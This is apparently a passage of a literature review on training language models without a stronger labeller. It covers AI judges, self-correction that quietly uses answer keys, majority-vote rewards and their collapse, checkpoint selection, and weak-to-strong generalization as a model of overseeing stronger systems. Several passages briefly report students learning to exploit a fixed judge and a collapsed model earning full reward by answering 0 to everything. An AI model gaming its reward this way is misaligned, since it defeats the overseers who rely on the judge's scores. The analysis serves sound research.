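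The score also depends on how the student learns from the related model. Imitating its answers gave 23.6%, while DPO on its preferences gave 5.2%. Sharma and colleagues assumed that using the same model as critic and evaluator would favour feedback in their experiments. Li and colleagues' measurements suggest it may instead have favoured the students that imitated GPT-4's answers. Some of imitation's advantage over feedback could therefore be leakage, though nobody has measured how much.

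Even an unrelated judge may reward the wrong things. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) asked model judges to rate answers overall and for style, correctness and other qualities. Across four judges, the overall score correlated almost perfectly with the style score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. When they altered one model's answers, adding a significant factual error to every answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. A high win rate from a model judge is therefore weak evidence that a student's answers have become more accurate.

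### Labellers no stronger than the student

Feedback would not need a stronger labeller if models could judge answers better than they write them. This is plausible for many tasks. For example, a reader can notice that a proof skips a step without being able to supply the missing step. Researchers disagree about whether it holds for language models in general. Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that models are often better at writing answers than at telling good ones from bad, while *Grad2Reward* (2026) assumes the opposite.

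*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) had already found that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for summarisation and dialogue, and taken a first step towards self-improvement. *Grad2Reward* offers a more direct comparison, in which the judge is a frozen copy of the student from before training. Each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. The method then estimates how much each token contributed to the judge's decision and divides the reward among the tokens accordingly.

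The student in the main comparison was Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers trained it with judges of different sizes and scored the results on medical and academic questions:

| Judge during training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| Copy of the student | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 |
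| Qwen3-30B | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 |

On average, the copy produced 94% of the gain that the largest judge did, so using a judge twenty times the student's size accounted for less than one point of the roughly eleven-point gain. The largest judge probably had an unfair advantage, since a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also graded the final answers.

A second grader, from the Mistral family, gave smaller gains. The self-judged student's average improvement fell from about 10 points to 7.5, and a Llama student's fell by a similar proportion, from 5.4 points to 3.5. These similar drops suggest that the Mistral grader is less sensitive to the improvements. Preference leakage between the first grader and the self-judged student, which both belong to the Qwen family, would not explain the Llama student's drop.

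The rubrics are a more serious limitation. They came with the datasets, so the judge only had to check whether a given point was present, not work out what a good medical answer should contain. The experiment removes the stronger labeller but keeps another kind of privileged information, and the 94% may not hold for a judge that has to supply its own criteria.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) use neither a rubric nor a judge in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that a student can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is better than what it already writes. In a simple demonstration, they trained a model that initially wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1. The model had learned to add more headings and went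 far beyond the number in the examples, turning nearly every word into a heading.

To test this on general ability, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better, which is usually but not always true. The developer of the most capable model could use the same method, since weaker models are always available. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2, and training the model to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain is very small, but a judge's taste can't explain much of it because most of these benchmarks have answer keys.

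The same idea worked better in a full training recipe. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on preferences that GPT-4o assigned to answers from much larger models. Geng and colleagues started from the same checkpoint and used the same prompts, but paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Their model matched Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks, so the stronger labeller seems to have added almost nothing at this stage of training. Stronger models used earlier may still have contributed to the abilities of the starting checkpoint and the small models, which this comparison doesn't test.

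A judge can even be weaker than the student at the task. In *RLSR* (2025), GPT-4o solved 42% of a set of competition integrals and the student solved 50%, yet training on GPT-4o's judgments improved the student substantially. Integration suits a weaker judge because checking a proposed answer by differentiating it is much easier than finding the answer. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that a weaker model's preference labels can be more effective than human annotation.

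As the student improves, though, it may also get better at exploiting a fixed judge. In *RLSR*, small judges needed carefully written prompts to prevent this, and larger ones were harder to exploit. *J-Zero* (2026) instead trains the judge alongside the student. During training, the judge's accuracy on a separate benchmark of answer pairs rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, with the largest improvement on conversational questions. That judge was very accurate from the start, so the result is weak evidence about whether a poor judge could improve as fast as the student. *RLSR* leaves open whether, as models become more capable, their ability to exploit judges will grow faster than judges' ability to detect the exploitation.

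## Self-correction and self-training that consult the answer key

The cheapest judge of a model's answer is the model itself. By 2023, several studies had reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them, a procedure known as self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the gains from two of these methods, RCI and Reflexion, depended on the answer key. The procedure they examined works as follows:

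1. The model answers a question.
2. The experimenters compare the answer with the key. If it is right, they stop and record it.
3. If it is wrong, the model reviews its answer and lists any problems.
4. The model answers again with this review in view, and the experimenters return to step 2.

This can only raise accuracy. A right answer never reaches step 3, so the model has no chance to spoil it, and a wrong answer has nothing to lose. If a is the accuracy of the first answers and f is the share of wrong answers that the model later fixes, the final accuracy is

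a + (1 − a)f,

which is never below a. Without the key, the model has to review every answer, including the right ones. If it spoils a share b of those, the final accuracy is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f.

At a first accuracy of 75%, spoiling one right answer in ten cancels the benefit of fixing three wrong answers in ten.

Huang and colleagues ran both versions, with at most two rounds of review, on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

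| Model and test | First answer | With the key | One round without it | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |

The GPT-4 figures come from only 200 questions per test, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. GPT-3.5's fall from 75.8% to 38.1% is far too large to be chance, and means that the model abandoned at least about half of its right answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, and that asking the model to review its answer nudges it towards another option. They also tried differently worded requests on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and accuracy fell every time.

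The gain with the key is less impressive than it looks. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would fix half of them in two rounds. This would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% without any ability to self-correct.

A programmer can use this procedure in practice by running a test suite on each attempt and stopping when the code passes. But, as Huang and colleagues point out, someone who already has the answer to a math problem has little reason to ask a model.

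### Models that notice their own mistakes

These results describe the models of 2023. Developers have since trained reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, and such models often stop in the middle of a solution to recheck a step. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and another model inserted an error into them, such as changing 1.5 to 15. The first model then continued as if it had written the error itself, without being told that anything was wrong. The experimenters used the answer key only to grade the finished solutions.

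On GSM8K, the reasoning model R1 solved 96.4% of problems without a planted error and 89.3% with one. Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't marketed as a reasoning model, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the much smaller Nemo 12B fell from 87.7% to 9.3%. Another reasoning model, QwQ, solved 66.4% when the error was in its own opening but only 24.0% when a different model had written the opening, so its ability to recover seems tied to its own style of writing. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, as Silver and colleagues warn, because a model presumably finds its own mistakes plausible.

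R1 could correct its own mistakes without an answer key, but its developers used one to train it, so its success is weaker evidence about fields that lack problems with known answers.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) did without the answer key in training as well. They trained small models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and used each model's judgment of its own attempts as the reward. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions well improved from above 60% accuracy to over 80%. The base version, which lacked instruction training, succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, and finding out which one works requires some way of checking answers. Countdown is also an especially easy case, because checking an attempt takes only a little arithmetic.

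### Rewarding agreement and confidence

A model that can't reliably judge a single answer can compare many. Huang and colleagues found that taking the most common of nine answers raised the accuracy of an earlier version of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K from 76.7% to 88.2%, without using the answer key. Several groups then used this vote as a training signal. Their methods use agreement as evidence of truth, as does internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels that are mutually consistent according to the model.

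Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions themselves but without their answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question. The most common final answer becomes the label, and a solution earns a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm then computes for each solution

A = (r − μ) / σ,

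where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Training makes solutions with a positive A more likely and the others less likely, and the next vote uses the updated model.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although it lost 1.4 points on the one science benchmark. On another competition set, a smaller model's single answers after training averaged over 20 points higher in accuracy than the untrained model's vote.

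*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) applies the same reward under the name self-rewarded training (SRT), and expects it to help for as long as the vote is more accurate than a single answer. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses confidence instead of a vote. Its method, Intuitor, rewards a solution by

(1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ),

where T is the number of tokens, pₜ is the model's probability distribution for token t, and U gives every token in the vocabulary equal probability. The reward is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. Intuitor matched training on true labels in mathematics and sometimes did better on other tasks, such as writing code.

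Voting helps on AIME even though the most common answer was initially right for only 37% of problems. Zuo and colleagues explain that 92% of the rewards were still correct. A weak model's wrong answers are scattered, so most of them differ from the voted answer and correctly receive a reward of 0.

But a high share of correct rewards is weak evidence that training is moving the model towards right answers. Suppose that 10 of 64 solutions agree on a wrong number, 4 are right, and the other 50 give assorted wrong answers. Then 78% of the rewards are correct, yet every solution that earns a 1 is wrong. Each of these gets an A of about 2.3, while all the others, including the right ones, get about −0.4.

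Some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, another benchmark, the average response of a 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624 as accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the model may partly have learned to finish its answers and present them properly. Other researchers have improved Qwen mathematics models with random rewards, which carry no information about correctness.

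### Why accuracy rises and then collapses

He and colleagues work out what a voted reward does to a single problem. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If training on one vote ran to its optimum, the new probability would be

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

which multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, a probability of 40% becomes 57%, then 73%, 84% and 91%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction, and it does so whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

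This explains the early rise. If the first vote is right on 60% of problems but single answers are right only 40% of the time, training that makes the model certain of each majority answer will raise its accuracy from 40% to 60%. For the model to end up well above 60%, as in the TTRL experiments, or below the 40% it started with, training on one problem has to change its answers to others.

He and colleagues observed such an effect when they took six problems on which the highest-rewarded solution was mostly wrong and trained a separate copy of a model on each. The training led to correct answers on two other problems that the model had been getting wrong. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces collapse to the same kind of coupling. The collapse disappeared when the experimenters removed a direction of change that the problems shared, and returned when they restored it.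 Collapse was also worse with more training problems and with a less certain base model. In the extreme case, a model answers 0 to every question and earns the full reward because its answers to each question always agree.

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, testing five rewards based on votes or confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Tuning delayed the collapse, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

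Training stayed stable for all 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer, but always collapsed with 512 or more. Even training on a set of 32 problems for which nearly all the initial votes were wrong improved scores on other benchmarks. He et al. suggest that the model memorises its answers to a small set without changing much else. TTRL's success on AIME, which has 30 problems, is therefore poor evidence that the method would work on a large collection.

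TTRL's success also depends on the starting model. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that TTRL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 58.2% to about 74%, the same as training on true labels. A 0.5-billion-parameter model fell from 23.4% to zero, because often none of the solutions it voted on was correct. Starting with easy problems and ignoring those on which no two solutions agreed raised the small model's score to 32.8%, close to the 33.8% it reached with true labels, but this method requires knowing which problems are easy.

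In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable when the reward came from voting, and even it collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) treats when label-free training works as an open question, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no formal account of when voted labels can be trusted.

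### Settings and checkpoints

Accuracy rises and then falls, so the result depends on when training stops. Even when the reward uses no labels, researchers could use an answer key to choose the stopping point, as with early stopping in the weak-to-strong experiment.

Zuo and colleagues trained with TTRL for 10, 30 or 80 passes, depending on the benchmark. They say they based the number on the size of the dataset, which a user would know without any answers. In describing their setup, they don't specify how they chose a checkpoint. They also show two failed runs on AIME 2024, with a different sampling temperature and batch size. The model's uncertainty stayed high in both, so a user without labels could have noticed the failure. However, falling uncertainty doesn't prove that a run is succeeding, because uncertainty also falls when a model collapses.

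The effect of settings is easiest to see in RESTRAIN, a method that Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, designed to prevent collapse. It gives some weight to every answer the model produced instead of only the most common one, penalises all the solutions to a problem if too few of them agree, and pays less attention to problems on which the untrained model was divided. A constant σ sets how evenly the weight is spread over the answers. Yu and colleagues compared eight values of σ on the same six benchmarks as their main result:

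| σ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (%) | 37.5 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 51.0 | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.8 | 37.6 |

The untrained model scored 38.0%, TTRL 42.2%, and training on true labels 51.4%. The main result, 51.0%, nearly matches training on true labels. Picking one of the eight values at random would average 39.7%, less than TTRL, even with the best values for everything else. The penalty for low agreement has two settings of its own, and for each, only the value used for the main result gave a score above 44.0%.

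Yu and colleagues don't say whether they fixed these values before making the comparisons. If they used the scores to choose the values, the selection advantage could be as large as 11 points. That is an upper estimate, because a sensible user would avoid the extreme values and a single training run can score well by chance. The method also beat TTRL by 7.7 points with a second set of training problems and by 5.2 points with a different model. If the settings stayed the same in those experiments, users could reuse them.

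The paper also leaves unclear how the reported checkpoints were chosen, which matters most for the TTRL baseline. TTRL began to collapse after about 50 steps in these experiments, yet its reported MATH-500 score is 8.3 points above the untrained model's, so the score probably comes from a checkpoint before the worst of the collapse.

Other papers are more explicit about using the answer key. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) defines its objective as the performance of the best checkpoint in a run, and finding that checkpoint requires scored answers. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), a successor to Intuitor, derives all its rewards from the model but compares variants of the confidence reward by validation accuracy.

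He and colleagues propose that a short trial run could help developers choose a base model, because the longer a model trains on voted rewards before collapsing, the more it tends to gain from ordinary training on true labels. Across seven models, this measure predicted the gains well and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. The researchers describe it as needing no labels, but they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the voted rewards match the true rewards, and computing that requires the answer key.

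A label-free substitute would have to detect collapse, which agreement alone cannot do. Agreement rose to almost 100% in the experiment with 32 problems, where the true reward stayed high, but it also rose in the large runs, where the true reward fell.

### Choosing a checkpoint from the training log

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to choose a checkpoint without a validation set. For each checkpoint, the method ranks the training problems from the preceding 100 steps by the model's uncertainty, measured as the average negative log-probability of the tokens it generated. It then averages the model's rewards on the most uncertain few per cent. The method selects the checkpoint with the highest average. These data are already in the training log, so the method needs almost no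 extra computation.

They trained three models of up to a billion parameters on three datasets and tested each on four benchmarks. The method was best or tied for best in 20 of the 36 cases. Choosing by reward on a separate validation set did worse, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

The method still uses labels in two places. The rewards in the log come from comparing answers with a key. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the share of problems to keep by measuring accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four benchmarks in the final test. They recommend default values for users who can't tune the share this way, and report that these are close to the tuned ones. The rewards' dependence on the key is harder to remove. If the rewards came from voting among the model's own answers instead, the score could keep rising during a collapse, because the model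 would agree with itself more and more on the hard problems too.

### Help from outside the model

A separate source of evidence can keep a model from reinforcing its own mistakes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check solutions before the vote, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't gain more support in every round. This works for problems whose solutions a tool can check.

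*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) takes the reward from a second model, which scores each response by the probability it assigns to the text. The method can also be used on open-ended questions, which have no final answer to vote on. With a larger model as the scorer, a model with 0.5 billion parameters won 70.0% of comparisons against its untrained self. It won 63.0% when it scored its own responses, and 55.8% when the scorer's weights were random, so over a quarter of the gain above 50% required no knowledge in the scorer. The best result also depended on a more capable model, so it has the same limitation as preference labels from a stronger model.

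Wang and colleagues buy true labels for a fifth of the training problems and count them openly. Their method, CARE, trains two small networks during the run. One predicts whether the vote on a problem is right. For problems with doubtful votes, the other estimates how far the vote would distort the values of A. CARE keeps the voted label where it seems reliable, buys a true label where the distortion seems largest, and discards the remaining problems. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

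| Labels used in training | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Votes only (TTRL) | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, with 20% true labels at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE, with 20% true labels | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Adding true labels for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference, because the wrong votes on the rest remained. Training on that fifth alone worked better than combining it with the votes. Wang and colleagues also found that masking the wrong votes prevented collapse, though they needed the full answer key to identify those votes in that experiment. Much of CARE's advantage may therefore come from what it discards.

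A user who can buy labels can also choose a checkpoint legitimately. CARE's budget covers several thousand problems, and testing each checkpoint on 500 held-out problems would estimate its accuracy with a standard error of about two percentage points. That is precise enough to stop training well before a collapse, provided that somebody can answer those 500 problems.

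## Weak models supervising strong ones

People can still label problems that nobody can answer reliably, but some of the labels will be wrong. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI simulated this situation by training a large language model on labels from a much smaller one. The large model usually did better at the task than the small one, a result they call weak-to-strong generalization. They suggest that the large model already has most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict vast amounts of text. If so, the weak labels only need to show it which task to do.

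### Performance gap recovered

The small model, or weak supervisor, learns from correct labels for half of a dataset, and its answers to the other half are the weak labels. The student is a large model trained on the weak labels, and the ceiling is another copy trained on correct labels. As a formula, performance gap recovered is

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The earlier example, with a supervisor at 60%, a student at 70% and a ceiling at 80%, gives 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, would get 0.

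Without any special method, the PGR on language tasks was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess it ranged from near zero to above 40%, depending on how far apart the two models were. For predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, it was only about 10%.

Dividing by the gap magnifies errors in the scores. If luck in selection raises the student's reported accuracy from 70% to 73.8%, as in the earlier example of twenty equal variants, the PGR rises by 0.19, from 0.50 to 0.69. With a gap of 10 points, the same error would raise it by 0.38. Even without selection, this PGR would have a standard error of about 0.12 if the three scores were independent and each based on 500 items. A badly trained ceiling model also raises the PGR. If the ceiling model reached only 76%, a student with 70% accuracy would get 0.63 instead of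 0.50.

PGR also doesn't show whether the weak labels helped, because its baseline is the supervisor's score rather than the student's own score before training on them. In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no extra training.

### Where the correct labels enter

Correct labels have several uses in this design:

| Use of correct labels | Could a real overseer do the same? |
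|---|---|
| Balancing the two classes in the language datasets | No |
| Training the weak supervisor | Roughly, since people bring their own competence |
| Checking methods repeatedly during development | Only on tasks that people can grade |
| Stopping at the best checkpoint, in a separate analysis | No |
| Training the ceiling and scoring the result | No, but this doesn't change the student |

Training the supervisor on correct labels helps it more than it may seem to, because the supervisor learns from the same kind of examples that it will later label. People would more likely learn from problems they can solve and then judge problems of another kind. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that when the supervisor learned from one kind of data and labeled another, the student ended up worse than its supervisor for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

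Burns and colleagues took precautions with the repeated checks. They held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks, and they tuned hyperparameters only on smaller models and eight of the 22 language datasets. A setting that did well on those eight by luck would probably have done worse on the others. A real overseer could partly use this method by tuning on tasks that people can grade and hoping that the settings carry over. On a similar problem, the AI agents of Wen and colleagues, which had unlimited checks, reached a PGR of 0.97, while two researchers had reached 0.23.

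Holding out datasets doesn't help an overseer decide which method suits a new kind of task. Burns and colleagues found a different best method in each of their three areas:

- On language tasks, it was an additional loss that rewards the student for being confident.
- In chess, it was bootstrapping, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which supervises a larger one still.
- For predicting preferences, it was extra training on the text of the conversations, ignoring which answers people preferred.

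Bootstrapping brought only small improvements on language tasks and none in predicting preferences. The researchers could see this because they had the correct answers. On an unfamiliar task, an overseer would have to guess whether a method helps, and a wrong guess can make the student worse. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tested the confidence loss with GPT-2 as the supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter model as the student. It raised the PGR from 46% to 61% on SciQ, a set of science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a text, it lowered the PGR from 4% to −11%, which means the student did worse than GPT-2.

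### Stopping on the true labels

A student that trains for long enough on weak labels starts to learn the supervisor's mistakes. When the two models are far apart in size, the student's true accuracy often rises and then falls, even before it has seen every example once. The best checkpoint is then partway through training, and someone with the correct labels can find it.

Burns and colleagues measured what this is worth, in percentage points of PGR:

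| Task | Method | Compared with | Gain from stopping on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting preferences | Plain training | End of training | About 5 |
| Language tasks | Plain training | End of training | 15 |
| Language tasks | Plain training | Stopping on weak labels | 10 |
| Language tasks, large gaps only | Plain training | Stopping on weak labels | 15 |
| Language tasks, large gaps only | Confidence loss | Stopping on weak labels | About 5 |

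The comparisons with stopping on weak labels are the most informative because an overseer could use that method, keeping the checkpoint that agrees best with the supervisor on held-out examples. The 10 points therefore estimate the selection advantage over a usable alternative. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling were 20 points, they would equal 2 points of accuracy. Part of the gain may be selection noise, since Burns and colleagues note that their best test accuracies may be slightly too high because the evaluations were noisy.

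Burns and colleagues kept stopping on true labels out of their main results. Their main language experiments stopped on weak labels, and those on chess and preferences ran to the end. They did use true labels for a more hopeful figure on predicting preferences, where stopping on them, combined with the extra training on conversations, brought the PGR to between 30% and 40%. That would be competitive with the other two areas. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, they also list "optimal early stopping" among approaches that show "signs of life", and readers could easily mistake it for a usable method.

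Theory doesn't yet provide a practical way to choose when to stop training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model, there is a stopping time at which the student answers every training example correctly, including those the supervisor got wrong. But the formula for that time depends on properties of the data that a user would have to know or estimate.

The confidence loss offers a way to need the answers less. For an example x, it is

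L = (1 − α) CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α CE(f(x), f̂(x)),

where f(x) is the student's prediction, f_w(x) is the weak label, f̂(x) is the student's own prediction rounded to a definite yes or no, and CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from its target. The weight α rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. The second term lets the student hold on to an answer that the supervisor disputes. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, and it also reduced the damage from training too long.

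However, this loss uses the fact that the classes are balanced. It sets the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as yes. If only three examples in a batch of 32 deserved a yes, it would push 16 towards that answer. Burns and colleagues say that for unbalanced tasks the share of yes answers should come from the weak labels, which an overseer would have. They report that the balancing made little difference for most models and datasets, though it helped significantly in a few cases.

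### Advantages built into the task

Burns and colleagues name two ways their setup may be easier than the problem it represents. Both give the student help that a future system may lack, though neither involves showing it a correct label.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes imitation saliency as one way its experiments differ from humans supervising a stronger model. A future model trained on enormous amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. If people then train it on their own judgments, it may simply learn to predict those judgments, including the wrong ones. The student in the experiments had no such practice at predicting its supervisor, a small language model. Larger students agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did.

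The researchers tested how much this matters by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's answer and asked the student what it thought, which made the answer very easy to copy. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, since no real overseer would put a wrong answer beside each question, but it shows that the high scores depend on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to predict.

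A milder test supports this conclusion. When the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly and hardly improved on it, but when the mistakes were random, the student did far better than the labels it was trained on. The gain also depends on how much the student's knowledge differs from the supervisor's, which *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines in 12 pairs of open models.

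The other difference is pretraining leakage. The student was pretrained on human text that probably contains many of the answers, or at least similar questions with good answers. The chess games in the pretraining data were all by players rated 1800 or higher, so the model had trained on plenty of strong play before weak supervision began. Nobody will have written examples of work beyond human ability, and Burns and colleagues expect knowledge of how to do such work to be harder to draw out.

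They checked this with two image models pretrained without labels, using AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise both. The smaller student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the larger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. Their PGRs were 58% and 42%, so weak-to-strong generalization doesn't require a student that saw the answers in pretraining. However, the images were of ordinary objects, and the larger student recovered less of its gap.

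In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect develops during pretraining. They trained 154 checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model and 317 of another to predict human preferences, using labels from a 1-billion-parameter model. Students from the earliest checkpoints, such as the first 15 of the 154, failed to beat their supervisor. Later students beat it, with scores that rose and then levelled off. The result fits the idea that weak labels bring out what a model already has, but it doesn't separate useful general knowledge from answers the model had read, because both accumulate during pretraining.

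Yao and colleagues also found that a student's eventual success was closely related to how well a linear classifier could read the right answer from the model before any training on weak labels. Measuring the classifier's accuracy requires correct labels, so an overseer without them could not use it as an early test.

### Learning when to trust a label

Some recent methods bring in correct labels from other tasks. Lang, Huang and Li use them to find questions that the student can already answer without help:

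1. The student answers questions from ARC, a science exam dataset, and the researchers compare its answers with the key.
2. They train a classifier, built on the student, to predict whether it will get a question right.
3. On the target task, the student learns from its own answer whenever the classifier gives it more than an 80% chance of being right.
4. Otherwise it learns from the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

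The researchers ran the method with and without the classifier. They also trained the classifier alongside the student without using it to choose labels, which shows how much the student gains just from additional training on ARC. With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor, the PGRs were:

| Version | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 63.1% | 30.6% | 21.1% |
| Classifier trained but not used | 64.4% | 33.1% | 29.7% |
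| Full method | 70.8% | 40.7% | 44.6% |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from choosing between labels. Accuracy differs between the first and last rows by 0.7, 1.1 and 2.5 points. The gap on SciQ is less than 10 points, so a small gain in accuracy there is a large gain in PGR. When the researchers trained the classifier on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, instead of ARC, accuracy on SciQ was no higher than without a classifier.

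A real overseer could supply these labels, since ARC consists of school science questions and people can grade many tasks like it. In this respect, the method follows the rule that training should use only what the real trainers will have. However, it depends on the classifier still working on questions that nobody can grade.

The results on transfer are discouraging. Lang, Huang and Li measured how often a classifier trained on ARC scored a question the student could answer above one it couldn't, where chance is 50%. The rate was 89% on SciQ, 80% on CosmosQA, 64% on Winogrande and 48% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A classifier trained on GSM8K itself reached 69%, so the student's knowledge was partly predictable there, but not by the ARC classifier. They tested the full method only on the three tasks where transfer was good. An overseer couldn't measure these rates on the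 real task, because doing so requires the correct answers.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) focus on the supervisor instead, using a classifier to estimate from the supervisor's internal activations whether its label is right. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores. The researchers describe the results as near-lossless, meaning that in many cases a student trained this way was statistically indistinguishable from one trained on the same number of correct labels.

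They report recovery, which measures progress from the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's, so the figures aren't comparable with PGR. These are the accuracies of a 13-billion-parameter student with a 1-billion-parameter supervisor, with the PGR worked out from them:

| | General knowledge | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 43.1% | 28.5% |
| Untrained student | 73.8% | 0.0% |
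| Student, randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 38.3% |
| Student, trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 41.5% |
| Student, correct labels | 81.2% | 54.5% |
| Recovery with trusted labels | 96% | 76% |
| PGR with trusted labels | 99% | 50% |

On general knowledge, PGR is far too lenient, because the untrained student would already score 81%. Recovery shows that random weak labels achieved only 12% of the possible improvement and that the classifier accounted for nearly all of the improvement. In chess, the untrained student scored zero in the required format, so recovery counts learning the format as improvement, and PGR is the stricter measure. Random weak labels already gave a recovery of 70% in chess.

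The source of the correct labels also differs. For general knowledge, the classifier learned from one multiple-choice benchmark and then judged labels on five others. An overseer could similarly train a classifier on questions that people can answer. For chess, the classifier learned from puzzles in the same database as the target puzzles. Anyone with those solutions could train the student on them directly, so the chess result is weak evidence about tasks without known answers.

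Uzunoğlu and colleagues defend the use of labels by arguing that they are plentiful for some tasks and scarce for others, and that what the classifier learns from the first can transfer to the second. Transfer worked well between benchmarks with the same format but less well when the format changed, as from multiple-choice questions to chess. They acknowledge that the method needs a labelled source, which limits its use where there is no ground truth.

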